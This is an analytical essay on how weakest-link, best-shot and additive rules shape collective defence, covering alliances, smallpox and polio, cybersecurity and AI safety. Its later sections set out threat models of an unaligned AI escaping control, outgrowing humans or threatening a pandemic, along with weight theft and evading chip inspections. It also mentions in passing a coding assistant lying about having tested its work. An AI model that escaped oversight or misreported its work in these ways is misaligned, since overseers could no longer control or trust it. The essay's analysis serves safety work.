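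The defender gains less safety from this habit than it might seem. A defender who expected a single strike of 35 would still have to cover all ten targets, since any of them could be attacked, but would gain by cutting the protection on each to about 24. The defence would then hold only 41% of the time.

These tests leave out the harder case, in which separate defenders must match one another's effort while an attacker looks for the weakest. The minimum-effort experiments suggest that a large group of defenders who could not talk would do badly. It is unclear whether facing an attacker would help them coordinate, as facing a competing group did in Riechmann and Weimann's experiment, because an attacker gives the defenders a common threat but no example to follow.

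### Language models in a two-player version

*GT-HARMBENCH*, a set of 1,535 written scenarios by Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), includes 317 based on the stag hunt. In this game, two players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst, so not cooperating is safer. The game resembles a minimum-effort game with two players and two levels of effort. The scenarios describe high-stakes situations, such as deciding whether to adopt a safety practice that works only if the other side adopts it too.

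On average, 15 language models chose the cooperative option 57% of the time, ranging from 20% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85% for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B. Two players who each cooperated independently at the average rate would both cooperate in only about a third of their encounters. The average was 80% in games where the players only had to match and neither option was safer. This suggests that the models, like the students, had more trouble with the risk of relying on someone else than with matching.

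More capable models did not always cooperate more. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 31% of the stag-hunt scenarios, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B did so in 79%. Each scenario was a single decision with one other player. The results therefore cannot show whether a larger group of models would fall to the level of its least cooperative member over repeated rounds, or whether a few rounds with the same partner would raise cooperation, as they did among the students.

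## Field evidence from alliances, disease eradication and computer security

Outside the laboratory, nobody sets the aggregation rule or records each member's effort, so researchers usually have to infer the rule from spending and outcomes. Spending is a rough guide to effort, because a defence budget also covers pensions and forces that do nothing for the allies. Outcomes are ambiguous too, since a year without war may mean that an alliance is strong or that nobody planned to attack it. In computer security, even spending is hard to establish. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions estimates of the cost of offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million.

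Researchers with perfect records of effort might still be unable to identify the rule. In the contest between the 90/15/15 and 60/30/30 groups, the additive rule with linear costs predicts the same efforts as the best-shot rule with the strong members active. But if a weak member of the 90/15/15 group began to contribute 5 units of effort and the rival's effort stayed the same, the strong member would cut back by 5 under the additive rule and would not change its effort under the best-shot rule. To distinguish the rules, field researchers therefore need to watch members react to one another over time.

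### Military alliances

Allies have published defence budgets for more than a century, so alliances are one of the few places where such reactions can be observed. In *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances*, Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler (1994) asked how to combine members' defence efforts into a single figure for the alliance, which earlier work had done by adding up spending or manpower. They compared that approach with the best-shot and weakest-link rules, and devised a statistical procedure for choosing between those two rules. They applied it to the Triple Alliance and the Triple Entente from 1880 to 1914, the Warsaw Pact from 1963 to 1987, and NATO from 1961 to 1987.

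The test started from the joint product model, in which a country's forces benefit both the country itself and its allies. For example, a navy that helps to deter a common enemy may also protect its own country's fishing fleet. A country with private reasons to arm will spend something under any rule, so the existence of a small ally's army is not evidence against the best-shot rule.

We can tell the rules apart because they differ in whose spending should matter to the other allies. The table shows how much protection a fourth ally could expect under each rule from three allies that spend 100, 30 and 10.

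| Change in spending | Additive | Best-shot | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 100 | 10 |
| The ally spending 100 adds 10 | 150 | 110 | 10 |
| The ally spending 30 adds 10 | 150 | 100 | 10 |
| The ally spending 10 adds 10 | 150 | 100 | 20 |

If the fourth ally's budget follows only the largest ally's, that favours the best-shot rule, while following the smallest ally's favours the weakest-link rule. But comparing these two extremes shows only which fits better, even if neither fits well, so an alliance with one of the milder rules that Arce and Sandler consider more common could look like a strict best-shot or weakest-link case.

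*The Triple Entente and the Triple Alliance 1880-1914* (Conybeare and Sandler, 1990), an earlier study of the two alliances that went to war in 1914, looked only at the direction of the allies' reactions. It found that countries treated their allies' military effort more as a complement to their own than as a substitute for it, with several instances of free-riding. One would expect this pattern if protection depended heavily on the weaker partners, but also if the allies ignored one another and all reacted to the same enemy. When Germany enlarged its army, France and Russia both had reason to enlarge theirs. Statistical controls for the threat help only to the extent that researchers can measure how threatened a government felt.

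NATO has the longest run of studies. In 1966, Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found that its larger members carried a disproportionate share of the burden in the early 1960s. The alliance then relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, and so mostly on American weapons. The link between size and burden faded later in the decade, when NATO adopted flexible response, which gave conventional forces a larger role. *The role of aggregation technologies in the provision of supranational public goods* (2011) covers 1955 to 2006 and finds a similar break, with a best-shot rule until 1970 and an additive one afterwards.

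The timing makes sense because one large nuclear arsenal may deter an attack on every member of an alliance, and a second adds much less, whereas each member's tanks and divisions add to the alliance's total strength. If this reading is right, the rule for combining the allies' efforts came partly from a doctrine that they had chosen and could change.

New technology alone does not seem to be enough to change which rule fits an alliance, and a description of the technology can suggest the wrong one. In the 1980s the Reagan administration promoted the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. In *SDI, NATO, and the Social Composition Function*, Dutheil de la Rochère, Josselin and Rocaboy (2014) tested for a move back towards the best-shot rule in NATO, using data from 1970 to 1990. They found none, even though a shield that one country builds and everyone shelters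 behind is nearly a textbook best-shot good. They conclude that the initiative was a public good for the United States but not for NATO as a whole.

Studies of burden sharing do not consistently show a single break in 1970. *NATO's Approach to Multi-Domain Operations* (2023) reviews some that found no disproportionate burden after the 1960s, others that found the United States still carrying the smaller allies through the later Cold War, and several that detect free-riding since 2014. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* describes the evidence that larger allies spend more as mixed at best. Even a clear result would not show which rule applies, because theory predicts that a large ally will carry small ones under both the additive and the best-shot rule.

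### Smallpox and polio

Outcomes are easier to measure for infectious disease than for alliances, because health workers can count cases. Disease is also closer to Hirshleifer's island example, since a virus, like a flood, does not act strategically.

The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, when the disease was still endemic in about 30 countries. The last person to catch it naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977, and the WHO declared the world free of smallpox in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million, and international donors paid roughly a third of that. Many of the countries that benefited had been free of the disease for decades but had kept vaccinating because a traveller could bring it back.

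An eradication campaign is additive in its early stages and depends on the weakest link at the end. Imagine ten countries that each lose 5 a year to illness until they eliminate the disease. Each also spends 3 a year on vaccination, which it can stop only when all ten are clear. The first nine countries to succeed each save 5 a year. When the tenth succeeds, it saves 5 in illness and all ten save 3 in vaccination, for a total of 35 a year. The tenth success is worth more because the other nine countries have already finished and their largest remaining gain depends on it, not because the tenth country's effort has changed.

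The tenth country receives only 8 of that 35. If elimination would cost it the equivalent of 10 a year, it would not pursue it, although the other nine would gain 27 between them. They could persuade it by contributing a little over 2, which is Lee's subsidy to the weakest member in another setting. Raising that money is still difficult, because the donors' contributions follow the additive rule. The tenth country benefits equally whichever donor pays, so each donor can hope that another will.

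Polio eradication has been at a late stage for years. The WHO, Rotary International and other partners launched a global campaign in 1988, when the disease was paralysing an estimated 350,000 children a year in more than 125 countries. The wild virus paralysed six people worldwide in 2021 and 99 in 2024. Of the 2024 cases, 74 were in Pakistan and 25 in Afghanistan, the two countries where the wild virus has never stopped circulating. The number of cases fell in 2025, but the virus persisted in both countries.

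Those counts understate how much polio remains, because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. At that rate, 99 cases could mean something like 20,000 infections, most of them in people who never felt ill. Smallpox left a visible rash on nearly everyone it infected, so health workers could trace each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. With polio, a country may not know it is the weak link until the virus has spread well beyond the first few households.

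One neglected region can set back polio eradication in many others. In 2003, several states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination after rumours that the vaccine was unsafe. The virus then spread across Africa and as far as Indonesia. In 2022, Malawi and Mozambique reported cases of a strain related to one from Pakistan.

A country can protect itself in the meantime by vaccinating enough of its people. Polio keeps spreading only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. If that number would be 6 in a population without immunity, sustained spread stops once vaccination protects five people in six, or 83%. A country above that level may import a case but should not have a large outbreak, whatever happens in Pakistan. Brooks's objection to the island example applies here, because vaccination lets each country build its own wall along the boundary. But no country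 can safely stop paying for vaccination until the others are also free of polio. The weakest-link rule therefore describes when vaccination can end much better than it describes protection from the disease.

The same problem occurs within countries, where a high national average can hide a district with low protection. Suppose a country has ten districts of equal size, and 95% of people are protected in nine of them but only 50% in the tenth. The national average is 90.5%, which is above the threshold, but if people mostly mix within their own district, each infected person in the tenth still infects about three others. In 2022, a virus descended from the weakened one in oral polio vaccine paralysed a man in Rockland County, New York, where only about 60% of two-year-olds were vaccinated.

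Most of the money for the last stage of polio eradication comes from outside the two endemic countries. The Gates Foundation, Rotary and a few governments have long been among the largest donors, roughly as the additive rule predicts for a fund that benefits everyone. Relying on so few donors also makes the fund vulnerable when one of them withdraws. In October 2025 the eradication partnership announced that its 2026 budget would be 40% lower. Two months later donors pledged about $1.9 billion, with the largest pledge coming from the Gates Foundation.

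Money may no longer be the main obstacle. In Pakistan, militants have killed vaccinators and the police who guard them. In Afghanistan, the Taliban have restricted house-to-house campaigns, which are the most reliable way to reach small children. A subsidy raises the effort of a member who would do more at a lower cost, but it does little for parents whom no vaccinator can reach.

### One flaw or every layer

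The claim that an attacker has to succeed only once is most common in computer security. Lohn collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The argument that attackers need only one success seems to contradict one from the defenders' list, that attackers must get through all the defences.

The defence of a single computer network can follow both the weakest-link and the best-shot rule. A company's outer defence may have hundreds of entry points, and an intruder needs only one of them to be open, so that layer is only as strong as its weakest point. Behind it there may be further barriers, such as a second password or a locked-down database. The intruder has to get past every layer, so one that holds is enough to stop the attack, which is the best-shot rule.

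Suppose each layer has ten points and each point has a 10% chance of being open to a given attacker. The chance that at least one point in a layer is open is 65%. If the layers fail independently, the attacker gets through three of them 28% of the time and through four of them 18% of the time. If one stolen administrator password opens every layer, the extra layers add no protection and the chance stays at 65%. The dispute between the two slogans is therefore largely about how many layers a real network has and how often they fail together. Lohn also lists defenders' shared weaknesses among the arguments for the attacker.

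Artificial intelligence could change either number. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (April 2025), Guo, Potter and colleagues expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because of such asymmetries. Attackers were then already using AI widely against people, through phishing and faked voices, while most AI attacks on software had appeared only in research. Defenders were using it to detect threats but seldom to repair flaws. The researchers thought the balance could eventually shift towards defenders, especially if developers gave them access to new models before attackers. Lohn concluded the same month that cybersecurity is too varied for a single answer about which side AI will help more.

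Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, measured attack and defence directly, which neither earlier work did. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes between two teams of AI agents. Each team received an identical vulnerable computer, and one of its agents tried to repair that machine while another tried to break into the rival's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 and has since followed with much more capable models. With two teams per match, there were 46 results each for attack and defence.

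| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the rival's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender also kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept the rival out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders looked much better than attackers when repairing a single flaw counted as success. Their advantage disappeared once they also had to keep services running, and neither of the stricter tests found a statistically significant difference. Balassone and colleagues treat this as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers, but the evidence is weak. Attackers succeeded nearly twice as often in the strictest comparison, and with 46 results, a real advantage of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

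The comparison also depends on how a successful defence is defined. Repairing one flaw is a poor measure when an intruder can use another. But under the strictest test, a defender fails if its agent made no repair or interrupted a service, even if nobody entered the machine. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines, leaving 33 (72%) free of intruders. An owner who mainly wanted to keep intruders out would consider that fairly good, though some of those machines were safe only because the attacking agent was not very capable.

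The matches do show that defending a machine can damage it, which most of the formal attack-and-defence models leave out. Data captured by an attacker decided only three of the 11 matches with a winner, and points for keeping services running decided the other eight. Real defenders face the same trade-off when they delay an update for fear it will break something. Some of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and they end by urging defenders to adopt tools of that kind.

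### From finding a flaw to fixing every machine

The rule can also change as defenders go from finding a flaw to repairing it. Suppose a programming language used by many websites contains a critical flaw that both security researchers and attackers are looking for.

Finding the flaw is a best-shot task. Once one team has found and reported it, a second discovery adds almost nothing to anyone's safety. Writing the fix is much the same, since one good patch works for every site. Attackers also need only one discovery, so at this stage both sides follow the best-shot rule and compete to find the flaw first. Guo and colleagues recommend giving defenders early access to new models, which would be especially useful here.

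After that, each site has to install the fix, which may show attackers where to look. For an organisation with many servers, this stage is close to the weakest-link rule, because an intruder who gets into one forgotten machine may be able to reach the others. If each of 200 servers has a 99% chance of being up to date by the evening, the chance that all of them are is only 13%. At 99.9% per server, it is 82%. Updating them all from one central system avoids much of this risk but creates a single point of failure.

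The weakest-link rule fits less well between organisations. A bakery that forgets to update its website mostly harms itself and its customers, and the damage across the internet grows with the number of such sites. One careless site would endanger all the others only under further conditions, such as attackers using it to reach other companies. An organisation can also protect itself by limiting access to its site until it has installed the fix. Like the extra dyke in Brooks's example, this is costly but does not depend on what others do.

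If no mass attacks followed, it would still be hard to say why. Site owners might have installed the fix quickly, temporary limits on access might have helped, or attackers might have been quietly gaining access to use later. Decoy servers that researchers leave vulnerable would at least show whether attackers were trying to exploit the flaw and whether they could.

A shared software flaw limits the value of backups. A second server running the same software can take over if the first loses power, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in that software can disable both. An organisation that wants independent backups therefore has to run two kinds of software and pay to maintain them.

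### Several rules in one domain

*NATO's Approach to Multi-Domain Operations* goes further than the earlier alliance studies by applying several rules to a single alliance. It suggests adding up the members' efforts on land, at sea and in the air, where the size of forces matters. It proposes the weakest-link rule for cyberspace, because the loss of one point, such as an undersea cable, can disable a whole network. For space it proposes the best-shot rule, since satellites are expensive but the information they collect is easy to share. It treats strength in the different domains as complementary and combines them with a weaker-link rule. These assignments come from reasoning about the technology, and the missile-defence case shows the risk of relying on such reasoning.

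Combining rules in this way can change where an alliance should spend. If its strength is 10 on land, 2 in cyberspace and 6 in space, and the three are combined with the CES formula at γ = −1, one more unit in cyberspace raises total strength by about 3.3, and one more on land raises it by 0.14. If a single ally is holding the cyber figure down, helping that ally is a very good use of money. But if every ally is at 2, all of them have to add a unit to raise the minimum by one. With more than 23 allies, the same money then raises total strength more if spent on land, even though cyberspace is the alliance's weakest domain.

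The study's main prediction is that when one member builds up its forces in one domain, others gain more from building up theirs in another, which makes burden sharing fairer. This would be hard to confirm from national budgets because, as before 1914, allies who face a common threat may all spend more without responding to one another.

In the health and software cases, the stages come one after another, and success at one stage does not carry over to the next. A vaccine has to work in only one laboratory before the whole world can use it. Campaigns then reduce cases country by country, but no country can safely stop until the last one has succeeded. Once every country had eliminated smallpox, safety depended on the least careful laboratory that still kept the virus. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught the virus in a building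 that housed a smallpox laboratory, and died. Governments responded by reducing the number of laboratories that kept the virus, and only two, one in the United States and one in Russia, now hold the remaining official stocks.

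## Which rule fits humanity's defence against advanced AI

The campaign against smallpox followed different rules at different stages, and protection against advanced AI may too. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) matched parts of AI safety to each of the three rules.

They put shared standards for testing AI systems under aggregate effort, their name for the additive rule, because standards need contributions from many countries and companies. They compare these standards to the agreement to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Unsafe development falls under the weakest-link rule because it could endanger everyone wherever it happens. Every country where people build or deploy AI therefore needs basic safety capabilities and monitoring, much as disease control needs surveillance everywhere. Technical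 breakthroughs fall under the best-shot rule. If one team found a practical way to prove mathematically that an AI system will behave as intended, everyone could use it.

The additive entry is doubtful. Blomquist and colleagues worry about "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with looser rules. If efforts added up, a developer that moved would reduce everyone's protection only by its own share. Such moves are a serious problem mainly when one developer in a lax country can endanger the whole world, which is the weakest-link case. The ozone comparison suits the additive rule better, because a tonne of gas did much the same damage whoever released it.

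A fuller test is to consider each stage at which people could stop a dangerous AI system. Someone has to find methods that keep such systems safe, developers have to adopt those methods, companies have to protect their models from theft, and everyone has to refrain from releasing a dangerous system. If somebody does release one, the rest of the world has to resist it.

### Finding safe methods and getting developers to use them

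Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that people intend. Finding a method that works on very capable systems looks like a best-shot task, since one lab's discovery could serve every other lab. But nobody knows in advance which approach will succeed, so a second research team raises the chance of success, unlike the second-best effort in an ordinary best-shot contest. If five teams work independently and each has a 20% chance of finding a method, the chance that at least one does is 67%. If all five try the same idea, that chance may be little better than 20%.

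The discovery must also reach everyone, which is far from certain. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer often makes it more capable too. For example, better tools for examining the inside of a model might help people both oversee it and build a stronger one. A company then has a commercial reason to keep its discovery secret, and a government may have a military reason.

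Even a published method has no effect until developers use it, and using it may take time or reduce performance. At this stage the least willing developer matters most. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), an essay by the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes one hope for persuading such developers, a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. If customers chose the safer product, taking care would help a developer win, the reverse of what Polborn's model assumes.

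Customers can reward only the safety they can see. A programmer will notice if a coding assistant lies about having tested its work, but nobody will notice from ordinary use that a system would behave dangerously in rare circumstances. Developers therefore have less commercial reason to prevent a catastrophe than to fix everyday faults. Amodei also warns that commercial incentives can lead to a race to the bottom, and now thinks that investing in safety is not enough unless companies also slow down.

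### Guarding the models

Training an AI model produces its weights, the list of numbers that determines how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. When several companies have similar models, a thief needs to steal from only one of them. If a spy agency has a one-in-three chance of stealing the weights from each of three companies, it has a 70% chance of getting at least one model.

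The weakest-link rule applies only among companies with comparable models, though. Poor security around an outdated model does little harm, while the leading company's security matters even if every other company's is worse. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The improved security should protect Anthropic's most advanced work, but a thief willing to accept a slightly worse model can try to steal one from another company.

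The number of failures needed to cause harm also depends on what an attacker wants. In *Part III* of a series on verifying the use of AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a security processor built into each chip, which would let countries check that others are keeping to agreed rules. An attacker would have to tamper with many chips to break the rules on developing powerful models, but might need to tamper with only one to steal a model.

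Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device if a cheat slipped in 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance if the cheat needed just one. Random inspection is therefore a reasonable defence against large secret training projects but almost useless against theft of this kind.

### Preventing the release of a dangerous system

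The weakest-link rule seems to fit this stage best, since one catastrophic release would be enough. But separate risks add up, as in the earlier example of three developers. Suppose that in any year one developer has a 5% chance of releasing a system that causes a catastrophe, and four others have a 1% chance each. If the risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99⁴, or 8.7%. Under a strict weakest-link rule it would be 5%, the risk from the least careful developer.

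| Change | Total yearly risk if the risks are independent | Yearly risk under a strict weakest-link rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 5% |
| The riskiest developer goes from 5% to 1% | 4.9% | 1% |
| The other four go from 1% to zero | 5.0% | 5% |
| All five halve their risk | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Only the four careful developers halve theirs | 6.9% | 5% |
| A sixth developer arrives with a 5% risk | 13.3% | 5% |

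The total risk is nearly additive. Cutting the riskiest developer's risk by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.96 points, and the same cut for a careful developer lowers it by 0.92. The riskiest developer deserves the most attention because it has the most risk to remove, and its risk is probably the easiest to reduce. But a government that dealt only with that developer would still leave a substantial danger. For example, five developers with a yearly risk of 1% each have about a 40% chance of causing at least one catastrophe within ten years.

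The number of developers also matters. In the example, a sixth developer no worse than the worst of the existing five adds 4.6 points to the total, whereas under the strict rule it would add nothing.

The strict weakest-link rule is a good approximation when one developer is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the riskiest developer had a 90% chance of causing one, eliminating the other four developers' risks would reduce the total risk only from 90.4% to 90%. The rule also applies if every developer faces the same hidden danger, as in Polborn's model. Anyone who says that the least careful lab determines everyone's safety is therefore assuming either that this lab is extremely dangerous or that the labs would all fail for the same reason.

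### Resisting a system that is already loose

If a dangerous system does escape human control, the outcome depends on what it can do against everyone else's resistance. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out an optimistic premise about this in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources and the help of aligned AI systems has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much influence. This influence is flexible, like money or computing power, which people can gather now and use once they know what they want.

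The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about certain symmetrical games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy. In the AI version, the idea is only that whatever works for an unaligned system should also work for an aligned one, even if neither copies the other.

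If that is right, each side's influence is roughly proportional to its resources, which is close to the additive rule. People whose aligned systems control 90% of the world's resources would have about 90% of the influence over the future. The formula is the same as in a lottery contest, except that the two sides divide the prize instead of competing for all of it. A careless developer would do damage in proportion to its size. If it lost control of a system with 1% of the world's resources, humanity would lose about 1% of its influence.

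In the comments on the post, Wei Dai suggested that the assumption works better as a goal for researchers to try to make true. Wei Dai also argued that an AI that defers to people may lose ground to one that defers to nobody, because people make mistakes and cannot always follow a subtle plan. Christiano replied that an aligned AI would act on what its users would want after reflection, which includes gathering resources for them while leaving them in control. Christiano still worried that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

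Small handicaps matter a great deal if they last. Suppose aligned systems start with 90% of all resources and increase them by 20% a year, while unaligned systems, free of human oversight, increase theirs by 30%. The unaligned systems would hold more than half after 28 years.

Two other weaknesses can do damage much sooner. The first is that an attacker may need only one success. In the Colonel Blotto game described earlier, a defender with nine times the attacker's budget holds all of ten targets only 45% of the time, and all of 100 targets only 4.5% of the time. Under the additive rule, the same advantage would give the defender a 90% chance of winning. The second weakness is that humans may be unable to respond to an attack in kind. People need air, food and a working immune system, which software does not, so an unaligned AI could threaten humanity with a pandemic but humanity could not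 make the same threat in return.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in some of the areas that matter most, including biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. A small group can release a pathogen, while defenders have to develop a treatment and get it to everyone, and the operators of power grids and water systems are often slow to repair flaws. Giving everyone access to powerful AI would therefore not protect people automatically, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists.

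This argument is strong for pathogens, where one release could spread worldwide. It is weaker for infrastructure, since an attack on one country's grid leaves the others running. Lohn found no general answer for cybersecurity. The argument also concerns particular weapons, and attackers may not have the same advantage in other things an unaligned AI might try, such as earning money or winning political support, where proportional influence is more plausible.

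The other weakness is that humans are divided. Suppose ten states would each lose 100 if an unaligned AI prevailed, and the AI values winning at 100. If the states' efforts add up, costs are linear and each state decides alone, the ten together will exert only as much effort as one would if it faced the AI by itself, and they will win half the time. If they acted as one, with 1,000 at stake, they would win 91% of the time. The states have the same resources in both cases, so counting resources alone would not reveal this difference.

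AI agents might be less divided, since thousands of copies of one model could share a single aim and have no reason to free-ride on one another. But systems from different developers may have little in common, and the language models that Cobben and colleagues tested often failed to cooperate. Whether an unaligned side would be united is one of the less certain parts of the argument.

### One reckless lab or one careful one

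People who work on AI risk disagree about whether one reckless lab can undo the efforts of all the others, or one careful lab can rescue them.

Pessimists compare each human-level AI project to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are safe systems and others are dangerous ones. They think a dangerous system would do more harm than a safe one could prevent, because destroying or threatening people is easier than protecting them. In their view, a careful lab that finishes a few months early would gain too little time to change this. They conclude that the world should run as few of these projects as possible, preferably just one under tight control.

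Optimists point to what one responsible lab could do for the others. It could publish an alignment method that works on very capable systems. It could show by experiment that ordinary training produces systems that seek power, which would alarm other labs and governments. It could also show that careful development is profitable, so that nobody could use competition as an excuse. Having several labs makes it more likely that at least one will do these things.

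Pessimists answer that publishing a method would give valuable secrets to competitors, and that alarming evidence would help only if governments then stopped the other labs, which would be another form of central control. Optimists reply that a lab with an aligned system could still help while keeping its method secret. It could use the system to test other labs' systems, and outsiders who could not follow the technical details could rely on a regulator's judgement.

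The risks in the table show how both sides could be right. If a careful lab finds a method that halves the risk wherever developers use it, and all five adopt it, the total falls from 8.7% to 4.4%. That is slightly better than lowering the riskiest developer's risk to 1%. If the riskiest developer refuses to use the method, the total falls only to 6.9%. The best-shot rule roughly applies to the research that finds the method, but the method's value depends on how widely developers adopt it, and the rule doesn't apply to adoption.

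The same approach can test whether having more labs is better. Suppose each lab has a 20% chance of finding a method that halves every lab's risk, and a 2% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe without it. If any method found is available from the start of the year, the expected risk of a catastrophe that year is 1.8% with one lab, 3.3% with two and 6.4% with five. Even if the method, if found, removed all risk, five labs would be more dangerous than one, with an expected risk of 3.1% compared with 1.6%.

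This favours the pessimists, but the example assumes that a single lab would be as careful as each of several labs, and it counts only accidents. Many opponents of a single project object mainly to the enormous power it would give whoever ran it.

As long as no single AI system can cause a global catastrophe, a reckless lab does limited harm and a careful lab's example can spread. Once a single system can design weapons that threaten everyone, the harm from one reckless lab may outweigh the good a careful lab does. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, so the period in which one careful lab can make the most difference may be short.

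### Paying, requiring and matching

Lee's subsidy to the weakest member is hard to apply to AI. The developers who create the most danger are mostly wealthy companies, or states that would refuse help from a rival. Many of them cut corners on safety to stay ahead, not because it is too expensive, so a subsidy would not remove their main reason to rush. They might also use a subsidised safety method to build a more capable system.

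Transfers make more sense for monitoring. Blomquist and colleagues want basic safety capabilities wherever people deploy AI, including in countries with no advanced developers and little money. These countries may reasonably object to paying for protection against a danger they did not create, especially if the rules also slow their own development. Climate negotiators answered the same objection with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries bear more of the burden.

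Binding minimum standards constrain the least careful developer directly. They also reassure careful developers that rivals cannot gain by doing less. In the example, limiting every developer to a 1% yearly risk would cut the total to 4.9%, but a regulator would have to measure such risks, which nobody can yet do with any precision. The rule must also cover every developer that could cause a catastrophe, or the worst ones will move to wherever it does not apply.

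A weak safety standard can make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and specialists who adapt it for settings such as hospitals. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue. If a regulator sets a low minimum for the specialists alone, the finished product can become less safe, because the company can invest less in safety and leave the specialists to meet the standard. Stronger standards that apply to the right companies avoid this and can leave both the company and the specialists better off.

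Developers could also make promises that depend on what others do. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) studies players who commit in advance to a rule for responding to one another. In a weakest-link game, the best rule is to match the lowest effort that anyone else makes. This promise carries no risk, because someone who makes it never puts in more effort than anyone else. If everyone makes it, they can all settle on the highest effort, even if they are strangers who have never played before.

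The promises alone do not guarantee that result. If everybody matches the lowest effort, everybody doing nothing is also consistent with every promise. Gudmundsson and Hougaard avoid this problem by assuming that each player judges a set of promises by the outcome they like best among those consistent with it. In practice, a program or an institution would have to collect the promises and choose the highest level of effort compatible with them. This is not difficult, but the players have to trust whoever does it.

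Where efforts add up, the recommended promise is to match the average of the others' contributions, rounded down. This could help with pooled funding for safety research. Suppose five governments can each pay up to 10 into a common fund, and every unit paid in is worth 0.5 to each of them. If all pay 10, each gets back 25, a net gain of 15. Without promises, a government that paid nothing while the other four paid in full would gain 20, so each has a reason to pay nothing.

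If the other four governments have promised to match the average, a government gains nothing by refusing to pay. The average that each of the four has to match drops to 7.5, so they pay 7, rounded down. That lowers the average again, and their payments fall to 5, then 3, 2, 1 and zero. The threat of this collapse makes paying worthwhile, but it also lets one government that refuses to pay reduce the whole fund to zero. The promise therefore turns an additive problem into something like a weakest-link one. A sensible agreement would apply the rule only among governments that had joined.

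Blomquist and colleagues note that one state or a few may have so much at stake that they would pay for a public good even if nobody else contributed. This could work for finding an alignment method, where one success is enough. It does not help with adoption, because paying for American research does not oblige a foreign developer to use the results.

Promises about money are much easier to enforce than promises about safety. Gudmundsson and Hougaard have in mind programs on a blockchain that hold each player's deposit and pay it out automatically. A lab cannot deposit safety effort in this way, so a matching agreement on safety would need some way for labs to check on one another, such as the chips that Aarne and Petrie describe. Those chips would cover only the parts of safety that are visible in how people use computers.

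### Laws and proposals, and whom they leave out

American state laws on advanced AI so far rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers who train models with very large amounts of computing power to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish similar frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

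Disclosure can help a group coordinate, because developers who know what their rivals do have less reason to assume the worst. But each company largely writes its own framework, so neither law sets a common level of safety that all must meet. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

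The revenue threshold spares small companies the paperwork. Revenue is a fair guide to which companies can afford to develop the most powerful models, but a poor guide to which are careless. If the developer with the 5% risk fell below the threshold, the total risk would still be 5% even if the law reduced the other four developers' risks to zero. Neither state can easily enforce its law against a foreign developer that does no business there, a foreign government's programme, or someone who has stolen a model.

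On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but only after labs had shown that their safeguards were sufficient for the next step. Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on the limits, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

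In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as an elaborate way of having no limits. That goes too far, since a rising limit still constrains labs if they have to prove something before each step. Whether they do depends on who judges the proof. If each lab judges its own, the limit will be only as strict as the least strict lab makes it.

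The suggested yardstick is pretraining loss, also known as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Labs could also game the measure, and a limit on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

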